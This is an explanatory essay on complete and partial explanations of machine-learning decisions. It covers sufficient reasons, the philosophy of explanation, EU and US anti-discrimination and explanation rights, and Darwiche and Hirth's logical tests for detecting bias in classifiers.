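# Complete and partial explanations of machine-learning decisions, and what they reveal about discrimination

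## Complete and partial explanations of a model's decision

An explanation of an automated decision states the facts about a case that account for the outcome. It can be complete, giving every combination of facts that produced the decision, or partial, giving only some of them. The full list may be long, so people often settle for a short explanation, which can be true but omit that the decision depended on someone's sex or race. This matters most to people who must rely on explanations alone to judge whether a decision, or the model behind it, discriminates.

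*Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) describes a woman who is refused a bank loan and asks why. The bank replies that her income is €50,000 a year and that she would have got the loan on €100,000. This is true, but she would also have got the loan on €50,000 if she had been a man, and the bank does not mention that. She leaves believing that her salary was the obstacle, unaware that the decision also discriminated against her as a woman.

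### How a classifier comes to discriminate

The bank's program is a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, here "approve" and "reject". Its inputs are features, which are recorded facts about each applicant such as income, age or postcode. A protected feature is one, such as sex or race, that the decision ought not to depend on (which features the law protects, and against what, is a separate question). A classifier may use numbers and probabilities internally, but Darwiche (2020) points out in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* that it often amounts to a function from cases to decisions, so the same feature values always give the same answer. We can therefore ask what it would decide for any applicant, including hypothetical ones.

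The simplest classifier that fits the loan story uses two features, sex (male or female) and income (€50,000 or €100,000). Of the four possible applicants, it refuses only the woman who earns €50,000. It would approve her if only her sex were different, so the refusal is a *biased decision* in Darwiche's sense. A *biased classifier* is one that makes a biased decision on at least one possible case, even if that case never occurs.

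This toy bank discriminates directly, since sex is one of the inputs and the output depends on it. Deleting that input may not help, because other inputs can carry the same information, as a postcode may carry information about race. An unprotected input that does this is a *proxy*. Asher and colleagues' definition of bias allows a prejudicial factor that is not a feature of the model, so long as some combination of features picks out exactly the people who have the trait. Most real proxies probably match the trait often rather than always. The definition of a biased decision just given also misses proxies. If sex is no longer an input, nobody can change "only" an applicant's sex, so no decision counts as biased on grounds of sex, however badly women fare.

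The dependence can come from the labels on the training examples, because training pushes a classifier to match them. Asher and colleagues distinguish the model from the phenomenon it ought to approximate. If the labels record who repaid a loan, the model approximates repayment. If they record what the bank's loan officers decided over the past ten years, it approximates the officers' decisions. Where the officers rejected women they would have approved as men, a model that closely matches their decisions will do the same, so high accuracy on such data doesn't rule out discrimination. The inherited pattern still has to work through some input, either sex itself or a proxy for it. An explanation may expose that reliance, but if it deals only in inputs and outputs, it can't trace the reliance back to the old loan files.

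### What an explanation can leave out

A *sufficient reason* for a decision is a set of facts about the case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, and that would no longer guarantee it if any fact were removed from the set. The rejection at the toy bank has exactly one sufficient reason, which is that the applicant is a woman and her income is €50,000. Neither fact is enough alone, because the bank lends to men with an income of €50,000 and to women with an income of €100,000.

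Some decisions have several sufficient reasons. Darwiche gives the example of a classifier that predicts whether a patient is pregnant from a blood test, a urine test and a scan. One patient, Susan, tests positive on all three. The positive scan is enough by itself for the decision, and so are the positive blood and urine tests together. The *complete reason* for the decision joins these two reasons with "or": the scan was positive, or the blood and urine tests both were. A complete explanation gives the complete reason, while a *partial explanation* is true but leaves out some of the reasons or conditions behind the decision.

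A partial explanation can omit a whole reason, as in Susan's case, or part of one, as in the loan applicant's. If Susan is told only about the scan, she has a reason that guarantees the result, but she does not learn the other one. The bank has told the loan applicant only half of the single reason for its decision. That half does not guarantee the result by itself, and the missing half is the one she could complain about.

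### Truth, completeness and scope

People easily confuse completeness with truth, but the two need different checks. If the bank had blamed a missed payment that played no part in the decision, anyone able to run the classifier could show that the explanation was false by deleting the missed payment from the file and running the classifier again. The explanation about income passes the same kind of test, because she gets the loan when her income is raised to €100,000. The *provider* is the party that issues explanations, and the *auditor* is the party that uses them to check for discrimination. The auditor could confirm in this way that every explanation from the provider is true and still not learn whether sex mattered.

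The philosopher of science Carl Hempel cleared up a similar confusion in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965). In the example he discusses, saboteurs dynamite a bridge while an atomic bomb is already falling towards it. Hempel's critic Michael Scriven had argued that the bomb cannot be accepted as the explanation because it does not account for other known facts about the event, in particular when the bridge collapsed. Hempel replied that the bomb explanation is false, since it assumes that the bridge was still standing when the pressure wave arrived, and so adding detail would not correct it.

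A *local* explanation concerns one decision and a *global* explanation concerns the whole model, so completely explaining one decision does not completely explain the model. Darwiche gives the example of an admissions classifier with five features, one of which, whether the applicant comes from a rich hometown, is protected. The classifier admits Robin, and the decision has five sufficient reasons, three of which include the hometown. Because the other two do not, Robin would also be admitted from a poor hometown, so the decision is not biased. The classifier is still biased, however. Darwiche states that whenever some but not all of the sufficient reasons for a decision contain a protected feature, the classifier must make a biased decision on some other case. Here, one such case is Scott, who would not be admitted without the rich hometown because all four sufficient reasons for Scott's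 admission include it.

Robin's complete explanation therefore settles Robin's case and gives a warning about the model, but it does not list the applicants whom the model treats differently because of their hometown. Another applicant's explanation might not give even a warning, since the classifier may still be biased on very different cases when none of the sufficient reasons for a decision includes the hometown. A full account of the model would have to cover every possible applicant, which Asher and colleagues note may be impossible to compute in practice.

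Asher and colleagues also use "global" in a second sense, for sufficient reasons, because a sufficient reason holds for every case with the same facts. For example, the toy bank refuses any woman on €50,000, not just this applicant. But a sufficient reason still falls well short of describing the whole model, so here it counts as part of a local explanation.

### The philosophical background

People wanted complete explanations long before machine learning. In Hempel's best-known account, the deductive-nomological model, explaining an event means deducing it from true premises that include at least one law of nature. A sufficient reason is similar, with the classifier in place of the laws, because the facts and the classifier together entail the decision.

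Requiring a *smallest* set of facts also answers a standard objection to Hempel, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* retells. No man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant; John Jones is a man who regularly takes them; therefore John Jones does not get pregnant. The deduction is sound, but the pills explain nothing. It would fail as a sufficient reason, because "Jones is a man" guarantees the result without the pills. This helps an auditor, because a person's sex can appear in a sufficient reason only if the other facts in it would not guarantee the decision on their own.

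Hempel knew that everyday explanations fall short of his model. Someone who says that a lump of butter melted because it was in a hot frying pan leaves out the relevant laws, and perhaps some facts, that everybody takes for granted. Hempel called such explanations elliptical and thought their incompleteness "rather harmless". He kept "partial explanation" for a narrower fault, where the premises support only a weaker claim than the one to be explained. The bank's reply looks elliptical too, because it leaves out the rest of the woman's application. But the omission in the butter case is harmless because both parties can fill the gap, whereas only the bank can fill this one, since the applicant does not know what has been taken for granted.

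It is less clear that Hempel would have called Susan's one-reason explanation incomplete. He imagines a copper rod that someone heats and stretches at the same time. Heat and stress each lengthen copper, so there are two explanations of why the rod got longer. Hempel thought that neither is incomplete for leaving out the other if the question is only why the rod lengthened, but that both would be if the question were by how much. This seems right, and it shows how much completeness depends on what one wants to know. A patient who asks why the classifier returned "pregnant" may be content with the scan, but an auditor who wants to know whether any of the reasons involves a protected feature cannot find out from one good explanation.

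In *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, Railton (1981) replaced the sharp line between explanation and non-explanation with a continuum. The ideal explanatory text is at the top. It gives "the whole story" of why something happened, including all the causes, mechanisms and laws, and the derivations of those laws. Nobody will ever write one, and for some events it would be infinitely long. An actual explanation ranks higher the more it reduces a person's uncertainty about that text. Someone who learns that a Geiger counter is clicking because the rock nearby contains uranium learns one central thing about the text but remains ignorant of a great deal else.

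Railton's measure suits the loan case well. After the bank's reply, the applicant can answer one question about the full story, whether income mattered, but is no closer to answering another, whether sex did. The measure also shows that a "complete" reason for a classifier's decision is complete only in a limited sense. It covers the link between inputs and output but leaves out the model's internal workings and the history of its training data, both of which would belong in Railton's text. Because of this narrower scope, the complete reason is finite when the set of features is finite, and one can sometimes write it down.

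In Railton's view, explainers fit what they say to the needs of the occasion and need not recite as much of the ideal text as they can. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, say that the ideal text abstracts from the particular interests of the people talking, and that those interests then shape what goes into the explanation they exchange.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 social science publications about explanation and concluded that people rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number, and cognitive biases affect the choice. Such partial explanations are adequate in ordinary life. Most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball comes to rest, even though the causes go back to the Big Bang. This is possible partly because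 people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that such a question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because one needs to understand only the difference between the two cases.

There is thus a good case for short explanations, because people can follow them. Asher and colleagues concede that exact and complete explanations may be too complex to understand and require too much computation. But someone has to choose what a short explanation includes, and when a bank explains its own refusal, the bank makes that choice.

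### The kinds of explanation

The main kinds of explanation differ largely in what they include. The complete reason includes every sufficient reason for the decision, but a provider may give only one. A *counterfactual explanation* states a small change to the case that would have reversed the decision, like the bank's remark about €100,000. Asher and colleagues find this kind incomplete in three ways. A *contrastive explanation* explains why one outcome occurred rather than another by citing a difference between the two. An *example-based explanation* shows other cases, such as similar past applicants, instead of stating reasons. A language model that makes a decision can also explain it in ordinary prose, but that explanation may not match what determined the output.

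## What the law counts as discrimination and which explanations it grants

An auditor has to decide what an explanation is supposed to help prove before asking whether it is complete enough. EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and US law draws a similar line between disparate treatment and disparate impact. The first concept in each pair concerns the reasons for a decision, and the second concerns how a rule affects one group compared with others.

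### Reasons and outcomes

Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. A 2004 directive applies almost the same definition to sex in the supply of goods and services, including loans. The toy bank's refusal meets this definition because the bank would have lent to a man with the same income. The other person may be hypothetical, so an auditor with access to the classifier can make the comparison by running it on invented cases.

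Accuracy is no defence for a rule that openly uses sex. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), a city department required female employees to pay about 15% more than men into the pension fund because women live longer on average. The US Supreme Court accepted that this was true but still found unlawful discrimination, since many women would not live as long as the average man. A lender therefore can't justify using sex as an input merely by showing that it improves the model's predictions.

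Discrimination through a proxy is harder to classify. In the US, a claimant who alleges disparate treatment through a proxy generally has to show that someone chose the proxy because of the group it picks out. In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a proxy much like a postcode. A Bulgarian electricity company mounted the meters in a mainly Roma district six or seven metres above the ground, but at a normal height elsewhere. The CJEU held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons relating to ethnic origin, and might be indirect discrimination if it had not.

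Under EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when a criterion that looks neutral puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The law forbids such a criterion unless the party using it can justify it as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, treats disparate impact in much the same way. If an employment practice disadvantages one group more than others, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, an employee can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

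Even a complete explanation of one decision reveals little about how outcomes differ between groups. Suppose that a second bank never considers sex and refuses everyone who earns less than €60,000. The complete reason for each refusal is the applicant's income, which is not a protected feature. If women in that market earn less than men, the bank will refuse a larger share of women, but only a comparison of refusal rates would show this. Explanations do help to identify the criterion behind a disparity, which matters because Title VII normally requires a claimant to name the particular practice that caused it. She may challenge the whole process if she can show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

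Whether outcomes alone can support a discrimination claim in US lending is now disputed. Title VII has expressly covered disparate impact since 1991, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not expressly mention it, and lenders' liability for it rested partly on Regulation B, the rule that implements the Act. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule under which the ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact liability, according to a summary by Financial Services Perspectives (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the abstract of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

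The courts may not accept this reading, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. For other loans, an auditor who can show only unequal refusal rates now has a weaker case under the ECOA than a year ago, so evidence about the lender's reasons has become more useful.

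### But-for causes and motivating factors

Title VII forbids employers to treat people worse "because of" their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The usual test for "because of" is but-for causation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) the Supreme Court described it as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. This test is very close to the definition of a biased decision given earlier, and anyone who can rerun the classifier can apply it. The Court added that an event often has several but-for causes. The loan applicant's refusal had two, her sex and her income, so under this test the bank could not clear itself by pointing out that income also made a difference.

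The but-for test has a problem when a decision has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose an employer screens job applications with a classifier that uses three features: the applicant's sex, whether they hold a certificate, and whether they have a gap in their employment record. The classifier rejects everyone without the certificate. Among applicants who have it, the classifier rejects only women with a gap. Anna has a gap and no certificate, so she is rejected. The complete reason is that she has no certificate, or she is a woman with a gap. If the employer may lawfully require the certificate, her rejection has one lawful sufficient reason and one unlawful one.

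If we change only Anna's sex, the classifier still rejects her because she has no certificate. Her sex is therefore not a but-for cause, and her rejection is not a biased decision, although the classifier is biased. Robin's admission had the same structure, with the rich hometown in some of its reasons but not all. The missing certificate isn't a but-for cause either, because with a certificate Anna would still be rejected as a woman with a gap. The gap isn't one either, because without it she would still lack a certificate. So if we change one thing at a time, we find no cause for the rejection, even though it has two good explanations.

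Four justices of the Supreme Court made the same point in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). If two forces push an object and either would have moved it alone, they wrote, it would be strange to conclude that neither caused the movement. In 1991 Congress added a second test to Title VII. An employee can establish a violation by showing that a protected trait was "a motivating factor" for an employment practice, even though other factors also motivated it. Anna fails the but-for test but may succeed on this one, because her sex is part of one of the two reasons that guaranteed her rejection.

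Anna might not succeed, because Congress had human decision-makers in mind and it isn't obvious what motivates a classifier. Her lawyer would say that a rule against women with gaps applied to her and was enough to reject her. The employer might reply that its program checks certificates first and stops as soon as one is missing, so the rule about gaps never ran. A program that checks both conditions would reach the same decision as the employer's program for every applicant, with exactly the same complete reasons, so a court would need the code or the logs as well as the complete reason to settle the dispute.

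Even if Anna wins, the court can't award damages or order the employer to hire her if the employer proves that it would have rejected her anyway. It can still declare the practice unlawful, order the employer to stop it and award legal fees. The motivating-factor test also doesn't apply to every claim. The Supreme Court has required but-for causation for claims of age discrimination at work (2009), retaliation under Title VII (2013) and race discrimination in contracts under an older statute, Section 1981 (2020).

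The CJEU reached a similar compromise in *Draehmpaehl* (1997), a case about a man who applied for a job advertised for a woman. It held that an applicant can claim compensation for discrimination even if a better-qualified candidate would have got the job anyway. National law could cap the compensation at three months' salary in such a case, but the employer had to prove that the applicant would not have been hired even without the discrimination.

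The two American tests thus require different evidence. For the but-for test, an auditor only needs to rerun the model once with the sex changed. For the motivating-factor test, the auditor needs to find at least one sufficient reason that includes sex, and an explanation that mentions only the certificate would not reveal one.

### Who has to prove it

In an EU discrimination case, the claimant first establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The other side must then prove there was none. Secrecy can contribute to the presumption. In *Danfoss* (1989), employees could not work out how their employer had set their pay, and the women earned less on average. The CJEU held that in such a case the employer had to prove that its pay practice was not discriminatory. In *Meister* (2012), a company had twice rejected an engineer, who wanted to know whether it had hired someone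 else and on what criteria. The CJEU held that the engineer had no right to that information, but that a refusal to disclose anything could be one of the facts that support a presumption.

American claimants who allege disparate treatment have a harder time. Under the usual framework, from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the claimant makes out an initial case, the employer gives a lawful reason, and the claimant must then show that this reason is a pretext. The employer only has to produce evidence of its reason, while the claimant keeps the burden of persuading the court. A true partial explanation therefore helps the employer, because Anna can't show that the missing certificate is a false reason. She does better if she proves that sex was a motivating factor, since the employer must then prove that it would have made the same decision anyway.

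None of the rights to an explanation described below shifts the burden of proof by itself. How useful they are to a claimant depends on whether the explanations provide facts that shift it.

### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Article 22 also largely bars such decisions from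 using special categories of data, which include ethnic origin but not sex.

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people subject to decisions based solely on automated processing to "meaningful information about the logic involved". This right can apply even when a bank employee signs off on a credit refusal, because the CJEU held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

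How much explanation this requires was unclear until the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing its decision thought the agency had already complied, so CK went back to court.

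The court that then heard her case appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive at least four things: the personal data used (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores produced under the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so that she could check this information. With the formula and the intervals, an auditor could probably have rebuilt the scoring rule and, given the cut-off for refusal, worked out every sufficient reason.

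The CJEU granted something less, holding that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied, and must let the person understand which of their personal data the organisation used. It must also be concise and intelligible, so an organisation can't meet this duty merely by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. The organisation must give an explanation even if its model is complex.

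The CJEU said that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it told her how far a variation in her data would have changed the result. This amounts to cautious approval of counterfactual explanations, but the ruling does not specify which variations the provider must report. If the toy bank had to report the effect of varying each item it used, the applicant would learn that she would have got the loan if she were a man. If the bank could choose the item, it could repeat its remark about €100,000, but it would still have to disclose that it had used her sex, which its original reply did not do.

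The right therefore yields a partial explanation, though a better one than the bank volunteered. A short complete reason would apparently also satisfy the ruling, but the judgment doesn't require a provider to give every sufficient reason. The list of data used is probably the most helpful part for shifting the burden of proof. If sex is on the list, that doesn't show that it changed the result, but together with a counterfactual it could well support a presumption of discrimination. The list is much less useful for showing discrimination through a proxy, since it might include only a postcode.

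The CJEU held that a provider claiming trade secrecy must give the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling overrode an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A supervisory authority can in any case require the organisation to provide all the information the authority needs for its tasks, so it may obtain the material for a complete explanation even when the person affected gets only a summary.

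These provisions are in force but may change. According to the campaign group EDRi (2026), the European Commission has proposed to change Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions to a permission with conditions, and to let organisations refuse more access requests as abusive or excessive. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted with approval that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and the text then went into negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

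### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of decisions that rely on a "high-risk" AI system listed in its Annex III, such as those used for recruitment or for assessing people's creditworthiness. Under Article 86, quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation even if another company built the system.

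Article 86 is wider than the GDPR in one respect, because it covers decisions that a human makes on the basis of the system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it is probably most useful where a human has had a real say in the decision. By its wording, it grants only a partial explanation, since the deployer judges which elements of the decision are the "main elements". That explanation could help to shift the burden of proof if the deployer names a protected feature or an obvious proxy, but Article 86 doesn't expressly require a list of the data used.

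Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the original date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. In July 2026 the EU published an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. But Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the Omnibus leaves unchanged any date it does not specifically address.

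Article 86 may do little in practice before December 2027. The provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so a deployer could argue that no system yet has that status. The amended Article 111, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports the same conclusion. It exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III rules apply, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A bank that installed its credit model in 2026 and does not significantly change its design might therefore escape Article 86. People may also not know to ask for an explanation, because the deployer's duty to tell them that it is using a high-risk system also has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject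 right entered into force*.

Public bodies that enforce equality law can also request documents produced under the AI Act. The amended Article 77 lets them request these from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the developer or deployer where necessary. The Omnibus also lets developers and deployers of any AI system process special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that this does not oblige them to look for bias.

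### Adverse-action notices in US credit

In the US, a lender that turns down a credit application must send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days. Under the ECOA and Regulation B, the notice must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The CFPB's 2026 rule left this duty in place but changed the provisions on disparate impact, on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

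The notice only has to give the "principal" reasons. According to the official commentary to Regulation B, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason, but it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. On the regulation's sample form, the toy bank would presumably tick "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The applicant would learn even less from this than from the bank's original reply, because the form does not say what income would have been enough.

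The notice is therefore a partial explanation, and it does not shift the burden of proof. It puts a lawful reason on record, which the lender needs at the second step of the *McDonnell Douglas* framework, which courts also widely use in credit cases. The notice can help the applicant if the reason proves false or the lender later gives a different one, because either would be evidence of pretext. A lender that used sex as a principal reason would have to list it, but few lenders are likely to do so, because they would be admitting a breach of the same Act.

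Federal law gives rejected job applicants no comparable general right to reasons. Anna could use the motivating-factor test if she knew about the second reason for her rejection, but she would probably have to sue before she could make the employer disclose it.

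## Computing the complete reason for a decision

Anna's employer used only three features, so anyone who knew the rule could find both reasons for her rejection by inspection. This soon becomes impossible with more features, or when the rule is encoded in the parameters of a trained model. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) gives a method for computing the complete reason in such cases and two tests that use that reason to detect bias.

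### Classifiers as logical formulas

Darwiche and Hirth treat a classifier as a Boolean function, which takes a list of true-or-false inputs and returns true or false. We can then describe the classifier with a logical formula that is true of exactly the cases the classifier accepts. The formula's negation is true of exactly the cases the classifier rejects.

One of their examples is the admissions classifier that admitted Robin and Scott. It uses five features:

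- E: the applicant passed the entrance exam
- F: the applicant is applying for the first time
- G: the applicant has good grades
- W: the applicant has work experience
- R: the applicant comes from a rich hometown (the protected feature)

The classifier admits an applicant if

[E and ((F and (G or W)) or (not F and R))] or [G and R and W].

Applicants who passed the exam also need good grades or work experience if they are applying for the first time, or a rich hometown if they have applied before. Applicants who failed the exam need good grades, work experience and a rich hometown to get in.

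An *implicant* of a formula is a set of facts that makes the formula true whatever the other facts are. It is a *prime implicant* if removing any fact would destroy this guarantee. For example, {E, F, G, W} is an implicant of the admission formula but not a prime one, because {E, F, G} is enough. The formula has six prime implicants:

- {E, F, G}
- {E, F, W}
- {E, not F, R}
- {G, R, W}
- {E, G, R}
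- {E, R, W}

The first four come straight from the formula, but the last two are easy to overlook. Someone who passed the exam, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown gets in on the grades as a first-time applicant and on the hometown as a repeat applicant, so {E, G, R} guarantees admission regardless of F.

A sufficient reason for an admission is a prime implicant whose facts are all true of the applicant. For a rejection, it is a prime implicant of the negated formula whose facts are all true of the applicant. Every decision has at least one sufficient reason, because all the facts of the case together guarantee the decision, and one can delete facts until deleting any other would lose that guarantee. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) calls sufficient reasons "abductive explanations" and notes that some works call them "prime implicant explanations".

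### Two tests for bias

Under Darwiche and Hirth's first test, an individual decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains at least one protected feature.

If one of the reasons contains no protected feature, that reason still holds after any change to the applicant's protected features, so the decision stays the same and is not biased. Conversely, if the decision is not biased, no change to the protected features alters it, so the unprotected facts guarantee it by themselves. Removing facts until no more can be removed without losing that guarantee leaves a sufficient reason with no protected feature.

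The second test concerns the whole model. A classifier is biased exactly when some sufficient reason for some decision contains a protected feature.

Half of this follows from the first test, since a biased classifier makes at least one biased decision, and all the reasons for that decision contain a protected feature. The other half holds because every fact in a sufficient reason is needed to guarantee the decision. If the protected facts are deleted from a reason that contains them, the remaining facts no longer guarantee the decision, so some possible case has those remaining facts and gets the opposite decision. Changing that case's protected features to match the deleted facts makes it satisfy the whole reason, so its decision flips. The two versions of the case differ only in protected features and get different decisions, which makes the classifier biased.

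The reasons for a biased decision need not all contain the same protected feature. Another of Darwiche and Hirth's classifiers admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are both protected. Bob is a man with good grades and a rich hometown who failed the exam. His two sufficient reasons are that he has good grades and is male, and that he has good grades and comes from a rich hometown. He still gets in if we change only his sex or only his hometown, because the other feature is enough. But the decision is biased, because the classifier rejects him if we change both. An auditor who changes one protected feature at a time, as the but-for test in *Bostock* suggests, would miss the bias.

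An auditor who can run the classifier can still check whether one decision is biased without computing the reasons for it, although this takes seven reruns for three yes-or-no protected features, compared with one rerun for a single feature. The reasons become useful for the second test and for legal questions like Anna's.

Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, define a fair decision by its reasons rather than by reruns, partly because a rerun may require a person who could not exist when some features constrain others. They call a decision "existentially fair" if at least one of its reasons contains no protected feature, and "universally fair" if none of its reasons contains one. Anna's rejection and Robin's admission are both existentially fair but not universally fair.

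### Scott, Robin and April

The table applies the definitions to three applicants from Darwiche and Hirth's example. The last row shows what happens to Scott if we change only his hometown.

| Applicant | Facts | Decision | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | E, not F, G, W, R | Admit | {E, G, R}, {E, R, W}, {E, not F, R}, {G, R, W} |
| Robin | E, F, G, W, R | Admit | {E, F, G}, {E, F, W}, {E, G, R}, {E, R, W}, {G, R, W} |
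| April | E, F, G, W, not R | Admit | {E, F, G}, {E, F, W} |
| Scott without R | E, not F, G, W, not R | Reject | {not F, not R} |

Scott's admission is biased, since every sufficient reason for it contains R. If he did not come from a rich hometown, he would be rejected, and the only sufficient reason would be that he has applied before and does not come from a rich hometown. His exam result, grades and work experience would not change that decision.

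Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for decisions that have only one sufficient reason, and require the speaker to state all of it. So we can say that the classifier would reject this second Scott because he has applied before and does not come from a rich hometown. The real Scott's admission has four sufficient reasons, so we cannot use "because" to explain it. This usage is stricter than ordinary speech, and it would be a good rule for providers. The toy bank could say that it refused the loan because the applicant was a woman with an income of €50,000, but not because of her income.

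Some but not all of the reasons for Robin's admission contain R, so the decision is unbiased but the classifier is biased. The proof of the second test also shows how to find someone whom the classifier treats unfairly. We delete R from Robin's reason {E, G, R} and look for a rejected applicant who passed the exam and has good grades. Scott would be one if he did not come from a rich hometown.

April differs from Robin only in her hometown, and the classifier admits her too. Neither of the reasons for her admission includes her hometown. An auditor who saw only April's explanation would know every reason for her admission but have no evidence that the classifier is biased.

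This happens because a fact can appear in someone's reasons only if it can help produce the decision they received. A poor hometown never helps anyone get into this college. It counted against April, but she got in anyway, so it isn't among the reasons for her admission.

The classifier makes a biased decision on 12 of the 32 possible applicants. The complete reason mentions the hometown for 22 applicants and omits it for the other 10, who are the three admitted applicants from poor hometowns and the seven rejected applicants from rich ones. It therefore mentions the hometown for every rejected applicant from a poor hometown and every admitted applicant from a rich one. An auditor who can choose which decisions to examine should start with rejected members of the group that may be at a disadvantage and accepted members of the other group. In other classifiers, some of the explanations for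 these decisions may not mention the protected feature, but if the feature always works in the same direction, it cannot appear in any other explanations.

### Computing the reason with a circuit

Checking every possible case is practical with five features but not with many more, since 34 yes-or-no features already give about 17 billion cases. Darwiche and Hirth instead start by compiling the classifier into a *tractable circuit*, a network of "and" and "or" gates arranged so that a computer can answer certain questions about it quickly. The circuit makes the same decision as the classifier on every case.

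One type of tractable circuit comes from an ordered binary decision diagram. This resembles a flowchart that tests one feature at a time, always in the same order, with identical parts merged. Each test becomes an "or" gate with two inputs, one for "yes" and one for "no". An input is true if the test gives that answer and the conditions on the corresponding branch hold.

The next step, called consensus, adds a third input to each of these gates. The new input is true if the conditions on both branches hold. In that case, one of the original inputs is already true whatever the answer to the question, so the addition doesn't change any decision. It makes explicit that the answer doesn't matter when both conditions hold.

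In the last step, the algorithm filters the circuit by replacing every fact that is not true of the applicant with "false". Darwiche and Hirth prove that the result is the complete reason. For a rejection, the same procedure starts from a circuit for the negated formula.

Scott's case shows how this works. Suppose the flowchart begins by asking whether the applicant is applying for the first time:

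- The "yes" branch requires E with G or W, or else G, R and W together.
- The "no" branch requires E and R, or else G, R and W together.
- Both branches hold if the applicant has E and R with G or W, or else G, R and W together. The consensus step adds this as a third input.

Scott has applied before, so filtering removes the "yes" input. The "no" input leaves {E, not F, R} and {not F, G, R, W}, and the third input leaves {E, G, R}, {E, R, W} and {G, R, W}. The set {not F, G, R, W} is redundant because {G, R, W} is enough without "not F". The other four sets are Scott's four sufficient reasons. The flowchart's other questions also get a third input, but these add no new sets because nobody gets in by lacking E, G, W or R. Without the consensus step, the algorithm would have found only one of the four reasons.

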